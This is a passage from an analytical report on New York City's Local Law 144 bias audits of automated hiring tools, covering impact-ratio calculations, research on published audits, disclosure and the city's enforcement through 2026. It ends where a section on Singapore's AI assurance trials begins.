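New York City's Local Law 144 leaves less to judgment than a risk classification does, because every audit must include the same calculations. The law bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. An AEDT is software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. One example in the City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) is a program that removes people from an interview list after human reviewers have chosen them.

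The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law is binding and never had a trial period, but it was among the first of its kind, and researchers have studied the audits much as they would study a pilot.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

The formulas are in DCWP's rules, which the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) prints with the law. The calculation has two steps, and the first depends on what the tool does:

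- If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's **selection rate**, the number of people selected divided by the number who applied.
- If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's **scoring rate**, the share of the group that scored above it.

The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. The result is the **impact ratio**.

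Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

For scores, the city gives the example of a tool that rates 168 applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

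The auditor calculates the ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The city's examples use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, which makes 14 combinations and 23 ratios in all. The audits do not cover age, disability or pregnancy.

The law sets no pass mark. In the culture-fit example, four of the seven racial groups have ratios below 0.8, and the lowest is 0.58, for white applicants. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, confirms that Local Law 144 requires no particular action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

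### The 0.8 line and small groups

People usually interpret the ratios using the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice puts one group at a disadvantage, known as adverse impact. The rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

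The rule is losing its federal backing. The Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that the guidelines were unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind parts of them. The National Law Review reported in July that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York's formula is in the city's own rules, so auditors will keep calculating the same ratios, but there will be less official support for treating 0.8 as a warning line.

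A second federal change could affect the formula itself. Local Law 144 takes its sex and race categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the makeup of their workforce. If the form is abolished, as the EEOC (2026) has proposed, the city may have to write its own list of categories.

Even a tool that treats everyone alike can produce low ratios in small groups. Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of selecting any applicant, and the highest group's rate is exactly 50%. A group of 20 people will have a ratio below 0.8 if the tool selects seven or fewer of them, which happens about 13% of the time. With ten such groups, there is about a 76% chance that at least one has a ratio below 0.8. A single group of 200 people has about a 0.2% chance of a ratio below 0.8.

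The city partly addresses the problem of small groups by letting auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio. In the city's example of a résumé screener, only Native American and Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The group makes up 0.7% of applicants, so an auditor could have left its ratio out.

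Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to drop the 2% rule because it can hide the groups that most need protection. Their firm, Eticas.ai, sells bias audits. According to census figures in their paper, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders make up well under 0.1% of New York's population. People of two or more races also fall below 2% when the auditor counts men and women separately.

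The objection is right about large data sets. If a tool has assessed 100,000 people, a group of 1,900 is big enough for a meaningful ratio, yet the auditor may omit it. In a data set of 500, the auditor must report a ratio for a group of ten, which is too small for the ratio to mean much. A minimum number of people would be a better threshold than a percentage.

### The 116 audits

The largest study of the results is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities. The city had no public collection of audits, so the researchers searched for them periodically for about 18 months, starting in July 2023. They used search engines and checked employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, as well as auditing firms' websites. When they found one audit on a firm's website, they looked there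 for others. They also compared their list with other researchers' lists.

Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. One report disappeared before they could check their data against it, so they left it out. They copied the figures into a common format, partly with software and partly by hand, and compared every entry with the original.

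By early November 2024, researchers had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations, prepared by 11 auditing firms. The reports contained 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. The sample includes only published audits that the researchers could find, so it omits employers who never commissioned an audit or who hid a bad one.

| Finding | Unit counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
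| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | Audits | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | Sets of results within audits | 23% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | Audits | 54% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | Audits | 83% |

The first two figures differ because 53% is a share of audits and 23% is a share of sets of results. An audit normally has three sets: by sex, by race, and by both combined. A single low ratio counts the whole audit toward the 53%, but only the set it appears in toward the 23%. If all 116 audits had exactly three sets, the 23% would be 80 of 348 sets, and those 80 would belong to 61 audits, which is 53% of 116. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone, so about a third of the sets added nothing to the 23%.

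The share of low results is much smaller again when each ratio is counted separately. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 reports, in which 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. An employers' group could accurately quote the 96%, and a campaign group the 53%. Neither figure shows how many of the tools are biased, because an audit with 23 ratios and several small groups can easily have a low ratio by chance.

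In 41% of the sets that had a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. In the other 59%, both the group with the lower rate and the group it was compared with varied.

### Ratios that should be impossible

An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the formula divides by the highest rate. Most of the audits that reported such a ratio came from a single firm, DCI Consulting Group, which had examined tools from the vendor HireVue for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Its method of combining data sometimes compared groups with a group that didn't have the highest rate. The 54% figure therefore mostly reflects one firm's method and does not mean that half of all auditors misread the rule.

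One other audit seems to have picked the highest rate only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data. When a smaller group had a higher rate, its ratio was above 1.

The choice of comparison group can determine whether a ratio falls above or below 0.8. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 0.6, a large group has 0.5 and a third group has 0.45. The third group's ratio is 0.75 if the auditor divides by the small group's rate, and 0.9 if the auditor divides by the large group's. Using the large group's rate is arguably better statistically, because a tiny group's rate is unreliable. But if two auditors choose different comparison groups, their published ratios aren't comparable, even though they appear to be.

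The formula can also make a group look disadvantaged when it is actually better off. HackerRank, which sells coding tests, had plagiarism detection software audited. In those audits, being "selected" means being flagged as a possible cheat. If the tool flags 10% of men and 5% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.5, which looks like a disadvantage even though women are flagged less often. Gerchick and colleagues excluded these tools from their analysis of the ratios.

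They also found audits in which a group's selection rate did not match the numbers beside it. The city's own résumé example is also inconsistent. Its table by race shows the tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for a ratio of 0.97, but its combined table shows 172 of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex, or the employer never asks. DCWP does not let auditors infer this information from names or other details. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that these applicants are then left out of the calculation. The auditor only has to report how many there were. In some audits, they outnumbered the applicants whose details were known.

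Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each ratio. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and suppose that *x* applicants are of unknown group. The group's rate is lowest if all *x* people belong to it and the tool selected none of them, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected every one:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

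Dividing both ends by the highest group's rate gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

For example, a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the highest selection rate of any group is 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not have a known group. The lower end of the range assumes that all 50 belong to this group and none were selected, which gives a selection rate of 45 ÷ 150 = 0.3 and a ratio of 0.6. The upper end assumes that all 50 belong to it and were selected, which gives a rate of 95 ÷ 150 = 0.63 and a ratio of 1.27.

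A ratio of 1.27 means this group would now have the highest rate. Under the legal definition, its ratio would be 1, and the ratio for the group that previously had the highest rate would drop to 0.5 ÷ 0.63, or 0.79. Either group's rate could therefore fall below four-fifths of the other's, depending on who the 50 people are.

Among the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. Each lower bound is a worst case, which assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to that group and that the other groups' rates stay the same. The lower bounds can't all be true at once, because the same applicants can't all be Black, all be Asian and all be white. The 70% also includes some ratios that were already below 0.8 as reported.

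If we make the milder assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share falls to 28%. If the group in the example made up half of the known applicants, it would get 25 of the 50 unknown ones, and its ratio would lie between 0.72 and 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues preferred the wider bounds because earlier research, as they read it, suggested that people who withhold these details are unlikely to have the same mix as people who give them. The true share of ratios below 0.8 is probably well under 70%, but it can't be calculated from the audits.

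Much of the uncertainty comes from small groups. The city's résumé example has 2,571 applicants in its table by sex and another 250 whose category is unknown. In the worst case for women, their impact ratio drops from 0.98 to 0.81, still above the four-fifths line. In the worst case for Black applicants, a much smaller group, it drops from 0.84 to 0.51.

Employers could easily narrow these ranges because they already know how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 20 of the 50 in the earlier example, the group's ratio must lie between 0.69 and 1.08, however many of the 50 belong to the group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the number of unknown applicants selected along with the bounds, but Local Law 144 doesn't require either.

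### Whose applicants are in the data

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, which is any other data, and for 9% the team couldn't tell which kind was used.

The historical data can come from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. DCWP does not require the employers to have used the tool for the same type of job, and it sets no limits on the period or region the data covers, although the audit should explain any restriction on the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the applicants in some audits were not from New York, based on their demographic mix. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to cover the same period as the 2023 ones, which meets the yearly deadline but adds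 no information about the past year.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. For example, ten employers might each use the same tool on 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them advance 50 men and 50 women. The tenth sets a different cut-off and advances 50 men and 25 women, for a ratio of 0.5. In the pooled data, the tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, so all ten employers can publish a ratio of 0.95.

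Pooling employers' data can also create a disparity. Suppose one employer has 90 male and 10 female applicants and advances 80% of each group, while another has 10 male and 90 female applicants and advances 20% of each group. Together they advance 74 of 100 men and 26 of 100 women, so the pooled ratio is 0.35.

Pooling is still worth allowing because a small employer may hire too few people for its own figures to be meaningful, and a new customer has no records. A pooled audit gives both some information about how the tool behaves in general. It becomes a problem when an employer with years of its own data posts only the pooled result.

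Pooling may also explain why different employers' reports contained identical results, which Gerchick and colleagues call silent duplicates. They concluded that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. This can be legal, but someone who reads all four reports may think that each employer checked its hiring separately, when some of the numbers come from one calculation.

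Auditors may use test data when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined that term and sets no standard for the test data, to leave room for better methods to develop. With well-designed test data, an auditor could run pairs of résumés that differ only in the name through the tool and see whether the scores change. Historical records can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of a person's qualifications in this way.

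Some auditors used much less useful methods. One audit generated applicants' scores with `random.uniform`, a Python function that picks any number in a range with equal probability. With enough invented applicants, about half of every group will score above the median and every impact ratio will be close to 1, whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. An audit for Beamery, a recruitment software company, relied entirely on test data, and the dashboard showing its results marked all of them green.

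### Other ways to measure scores

The city's draft rules of September 2022 divided each group's average score by the highest group's average. In December, the city replaced the average with the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that both methods can miss bias. They worked at Holistic AI, an auditing firm that later produced a fifth of the reports in the 116-audit study.

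The ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If one group averages 60 points and another 50, the ratio is 0.83. Adding 100 points to everyone's score raises the ratio to 0.94 without changing anyone's rank.

The median avoids that problem, but it matches an employer's decisions only if the employer advances about half of its applicants. Filippi and colleagues show this with two groups whose scores both average 50, one tightly clustered and the other spread out. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the standard deviations were 6 and 14, for example, and the employer interviewed only people who scored above 64, about 16% of the spread-out group and 1% of the clustered group would get interviews, and the ratio would be 0.06.

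They proposed two measures that use every possible cut-off. Let *R*(*p*) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects a share *p* of all applicants:

- **AucDI** is the average of *R*(*p*) as *p* goes from 0 to 1.
- **PfDI** is the share of those cut-offs at which *R*(*p*) is at least 0.8.

An auditor who knows roughly how many people an employer rejects can give more weight to the cut-offs that would reject about that many. Both measures equal 1 when the groups' scores have the same distribution. Filippi and colleagues tentatively used 0.8 as the warning threshold for each.

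They tested the measures on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models and advanced people who scored at least 50 out of 100. They checked each model by sex and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the same groups fell below 0.8 whether the cut-off was the median or the company's real one. The table shows the groups for which the result differed in the other four.

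| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
| Model 3, two or more races | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.65 |
| Model 5, two or more races | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.66 |

The median missed three ratios that were below 0.8 at the real cut-off, though it missed the first very narrowly, and it wrongly flagged one other group. The proposed measures are not clearly better on these four groups. AucDI flags only one of the three low ratios. PfDI flags all three, but it also flags the Asian group in model 2, whose ratio at the real cut-off was 0.91.

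Filippi and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who knows the cut-off should use it. That seems best for most employers, since they have to choose some rule for whom to interview. Measures that cover every cut-off make more sense for a vendor whose customers use different cut-offs, or for a recruiter who reads down a ranked list.

Requiring everyone to report one simple measure still has advantages. The impact ratio requires only counts of applicants and selections, while many other fairness measures require data on which applicants would have done the job well, which employers rarely have for people they rejected. Applicants can understand the ratio without training. A shared measure also lets researchers compare tools, and Gerchick and colleagues could not have combined 116 audits if each firm had picked its own statistic. If auditors could choose the measure, they could also try several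 and publish the most flattering one.

These advantages are a reason to keep the impact ratio as a minimum and add to it. For a scoring tool, the obvious addition is the same ratio calculated at the employer's actual cut-off score. DCWP already allows auditors to publish more than the required calculations, but nearly all of the audits covered only the groups the law requires, so voluntary additions are unlikely to become common.

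### What an audit can show about one employer

Suppose a retailer publishes a ratio of 0.95 for women. If the figure is based on the retailer's own recent applicants for one type of job and the cut-off it actually uses, and the sex of nearly all those applicants is known, the tool advanced men and women at nearly the same rate. A ratio of 0.6 under the same conditions would give the retailer a good reason to investigate.

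Most readers can't check those conditions. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit, and in 62% of the audits they struggled to identify the job. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the 0.95 was calculated from other companies' applicants for other kinds of work.

Even a fully documented audit can't show why two groups have different rates. The tool may be undervaluing good candidates from one group, or the applicants may differ in experience. A tool can also be biased when the rates are equal, for instance if the women who applied were better qualified than the men and the tool ignored it. To find out whether a tool is biased, an auditor would need evidence on how well its scores predict job performance, which the law does not require.

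The audit may also cover only one step in hiring. Cen and Alur note that the rules do not say whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. For example, a retailer's software could advance equal shares of men and women to interviews, where managers then mostly choose men. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say they have seen the human decisions that follow the software's output significantly change the final outcome.

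They also warn that auditors depend on the data their clients supply. They suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited tools at random and run each one with its developer and auditor, to check that the data match the tool the employer uses.

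## Disclosure and enforcement under New York's law

Applicants can learn from an impact ratio only if the employer publishes it. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether the law covers its software, hires an auditor, posts a summary of the results and notifies applicants. An applicant who suspects a breach can complain to DCWP, which investigates. Researchers and state auditors have found problems at each of these steps.

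### Which tools count

The law applies to jobs based in a New York City office at least part of the time, to fully remote jobs tied to such an office, and to employment agencies located in the city. According to DCWP's guidance, it covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion and the final choice. The law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

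The law is less clear about how much influence the software must have. The City Council wrote only that a tool must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and DCWP had to define the phrase. The department proposed a rule in September 2022 and revised it in December after a public hearing. CIO Dive reported that comments at a second hearing in January led to more changes. DCWP published notice of the rule in the City Record, the city's official paper, on 6 April 2023.

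Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, set out the three alternative tests in the final rule. Software substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of these things with its output, such as a score or a ranking:

- relies solely on the output and considers no other factors;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
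- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

An employer that chooses interviewees by giving 40% weight to a software score, 35% to experience and 25% to references needs an audit under the second test, because the score has the largest weight. If the employer swaps the weights for the score and experience, the second test no longer requires an audit, although the score still affects who gets an interview. Equal weights also put the software outside the second test. Many managers use no weights at all. They look at the score, read the CV and form an impression, and nobody can say afterwards which counted most.

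Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different duties. Wright and colleagues point out that an applicant could encounter the same vendor's tool at two companies and find an audit at only one, depending on how each company describes its internal process.

The rule also applies only to software that itself determines which inputs matter and how much. Groves and colleagues (2024) note in *Auditing Work* that this excludes any formula whose weights a person has set, even a deliberately discriminatory one. An employer could use such a formula to deduct points for every career break without needing a bias audit, although doing so might well violate other discrimination laws.

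Groves and colleagues attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying and say it left most companies believing their tools were exempt. They analysed the 46 comments that DCWP received in January 2023. Civil society organisations sent 13, developers of hiring systems seven, employment law firms six, auditing firms four and job platforms three. Commenters mainly disagreed about which systems the law should cover and whether an audit is legitimate only if the auditor is independent. Labour unions and other workers' groups took little part. Some of the researchers had commented on the civil society side, so they are not neutral about the outcome.

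Other commenters mainly asked for clarity. In the first round, in October 2022, one commenter asked DCWP for more examples of tools outside the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asked for clearer audit requirements in a letter (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023).

Some narrowing of the law was reasonable, because nearly every employer uses software that affects hiring in some way, and a yearly audit of an interview-scheduling program would cost money and reveal little. But the first test would already cover software that rejects people before anyone reads their applications. Whether the law covers other software depends on the second and third tests, and both rest on employer habits that only the employer can see.

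### Auditors and their clients

An employer that decides it is covered has to find an independent auditor. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Its guidance rules out anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in either company. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer remains responsible for making sure an audit took place.

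The law imposes no duties on vendors, partly because many are based outside the city's jurisdiction. Most employers lease their tools, however, so the vendor often holds information that an auditor would need. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 and found that auditors had great practical and cultural difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The required calculation is fairly simple, since it uses only outcomes and applicants' sex and race. But the law gives auditors no right to examine how a model works or the data its developer used to train it.

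The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues identified four roles that auditors played, each with different services. The auditor's legal role is only to produce the report. Many also wanted to help clients reduce discrimination, but the law doesn't require employers to fix anything, so auditors had to sell that help separately. An auditor who hopes to sell a client more work has a reason not to upset that client, even without any of the financial interests that DCWP prohibits.

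New York created a market for audits without professional standards or a body that deals with malpractice. Groves and colleagues note that independent auditing in finance and environmental regulation usually works alongside both.

The interviews took place in the first months of enforcement. The team sent 42 invitations, and some of the firms that had published audits declined to take part. Auditors would also profit from a broader law with better access to data, which would bring them more clients and make their work easier. Still, the complaint about access follows from the law's design, which places the duty on the employer and leaves the vendor free to withhold data.

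### Searching 391 employers

The employer must then post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, in the employment section of its website. At least 10 business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. It can do this in the job posting, by mail or email, or through a general notice in the same section of its website. A general notice needs to be posted only once, and after 10 business days the employer can use the tool on applicants for any job, including newly advertised ones.

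Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audit reports and notices. They recruited 155 students at Cornell University, trained them for an hour and had them search the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and recorded anything that might be a report or notice. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

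| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 reports included 13 different ones.

The sample came mostly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs and is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. It probably also overstates how common the reports were. The researchers had already found 14 employers' reports in a trial search that summer, and they included those employers in the list of 511 from which they randomly drew the 391. If each report came from a different employer and all 14 employers stayed on the list, the draw would have picked about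 11 of them. More than half of the 18 reports may therefore have come from employers whose reports the team had already found. Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for much longer, found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

The search could miss notices emailed to applicants, because the students did not submit applications. It could also miss audit reports. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to the employers on the team's behalf, and two of the 26 that replied supplied a report that the search had not found.

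The students' misses are evidence about the law as well as the study, because an ordinary applicant, with no training and dozens of applications to finish, would be unlikely to do better. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit report and 17 looking for a notice, and often ran out of time. Employers put the documents in page footers, drop-down menus and FAQs, among privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audit reports were, though the researchers had told them to record anything plausible.

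According to Wright and colleagues, none of the reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. Most were tables of rates and ratios with very little text, and only three of the notices mentioned what kinds of data the tool used.

Employers must explain in the notice how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability. They do not otherwise have to offer an alternative, so for most people the only sure way to avoid the tool is not to apply. Some descriptions of the law, including the one by Groves and colleagues, wrongly say that applicants have a right to opt out and have a person assess them instead.

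### Null compliance

An outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or never had a duty to post anything. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, and they reject the conclusion that the 5% means the other 95% of employers broke the law.

They list seven situations that could lie behind a missing document. The legal column below applies the city's published rules to each.

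| What may have happened | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use an AEDT | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses hiring software and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It accepts that it is covered and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and has decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
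| It sent its notice by mail or email | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where people can't easily find them | Possibly |

Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Very few employers replied, however, and any that knew they were breaking the law had little reason to admit it in writing.

One employer used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. A missing report can therefore also mean that the law changed an employer's behaviour. That change was good for applicants only if the people who replaced the software were fairer, and the law does not require those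 people to be audited.

Some evidence supports the worst explanation, that employers withhold bad results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But very few of the ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. One employer had removed its report before the search began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

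The penalties give employers a reason not to publish bad audit results. The city can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one continuing violation would cost $547,500 a year, although Wright and colleagues could not tell from the law whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job posting. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish an audit to comply with a city law. A cautious lawyer might reasonably advise a client that posting a bad result is riskier than withholding it, particularly if nobody is likely to notice the omission.

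Even the posted reports don't reliably show which employers the law covers. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool. Others posted what looked like notices but said they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt a tool from the law. Because some employers comply when they may not have to and others fail to comply when they should, researchers cannot calculate the compliance rate among covered employers.

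### From a complaint to an investigation

Applicants are poorly placed to report an employer that doesn't disclose its use of a tool. In its guidance, DCWP asks complainants for details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants who never received a notice have the strongest grounds for complaint, but they usually won't know the tool's name or even that the employer used one. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by the time they published.

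In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) and Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarise the findings. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law. Both firms stand to gain work if companies expect tougher enforcement. The Comptroller's sample of companies may also include some of DCI's clients.

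The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general line for information and complaints. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls about hiring tools, and those complaints never reached DCWP. They referred one caller to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Most of the test calls did not appear in the system as complaints about an AEDT. The website had no clear instructions for filing such a complaint, and the department had done little to tell workers about the law.

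DCWP recorded very few complaints and had not tried to find out why. One reason may be that the department lost most phone complaints about these tools, as the test calls suggest. Lost calls probably don't explain most of the shortfall, though, because applicants have to know that a tool was used before they can complain about it.

Some records of real complaints were missing the subject of the complaint or its outcome. DCWP had also left many complaints unresolved or reviewed them poorly.

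DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had prepared a formal enforcement workbook and could have consulted technical experts at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it had largely used neither.

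The 17 are potential violations that nobody has tested in a hearing, and one company may account for several of them. If each belonged to a different company, just over half of the 32 companies would have had a potential violation. The gap between one and 17 is large enough to show that DCWP's review was superficial, even if some of the 17 turn out to be lawful.

A more serious limitation is how the department chose the 32 companies. It took their names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it was checking companies that outside researchers already knew had posted an audit. This was the closest the city came to searching for breaches, but it could not include companies that used a covered tool and posted nothing, which is the most basic breach.

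The Comptroller's staff also searched discrimination cases at the EEOC and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for employers and vendors that Local Law 144 might cover. DCWP did not routinely follow such leads. It also did not record the dates of known audits to see whether employers renewed them each year, and after acting against an employer, it did not check that the employer had fixed the problem.

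Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. On either view, DCWP could have read public websites and federal complaints, since that requires no special power.

### The city's reply

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, training for staff in different divisions, and a system for tracking each complaint from intake to enforcement. It also agreed to consult the city's technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews, system documents and tool demonstrations in its investigations.

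It declined to research why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported breaches, or fully investigate the potential violations in the Comptroller's audit, though it said it might look at some of them.

The argument about resources has some merit. To work out whether one employer's software outweighs every other criterion, DCWP might have to interview managers and read internal documents. It also enforces many other laws, so it cannot realistically do this for thousands of employers.

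The claim about evidence is much weaker. DCWP would have had little evidence of non-compliance whether it was rare or common, because few complaints could reach the department and a missing audit does not by itself prove non-compliance. The department could have checked how common it was by asking a random sample of 50 large employers what hiring software they use and how they weigh its output. This would have cost much less than investigating everyone.

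The recommendations it accepted should improve how it handles the complaints it receives and the audits employers have already posted. They do much less about employers that post nothing, apart from any that let a known audit lapse.

### The city's actions during 2026

The leadership that gave this reply left soon afterwards. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, and Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients from November, reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex, data-driven investigations. These changes partly answer the objection about resources. WilmerHale lists AI-related practices among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment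 decision tools. The firm expects enforcement, but its advice is not evidence that the city has fined anyone under Local Law 144.

The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy, presented in the autumn, emphasises enforcing existing laws. Levine spoke at the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI on 5 October. Two weeks later the city proposed a new AI rule, but it concerns customer service. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that companies would have to disclose that they use automated systems and let customers speak to a person.

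In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council also ordered the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools, including AEDTs, affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees. The Council passed the bill on 18 December 2025, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The report is due three months after the study ends, but the law sets no date for finishing the study. The law does not change Local Law 144 or cover private employers. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reports that the city has only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on governing its own AI.

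By August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed three things people can report: a missing audit, summary or notice. It linked to an online form that people can use without creating an account. The page still gave 5 July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin".

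## Singapore's tests by outside specialists

In Singapore's voluntary trials, the company using the AI and an outside specialist choose the test, whereas New York's law prescribes the same calculation for every hiring tool it covers. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital sector, runs the trials with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. Their main trial, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, ran from February to May 2025. It brought together 16 testing firms and 17 deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system or supply it to clients.

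### The first AI Verify toolkit

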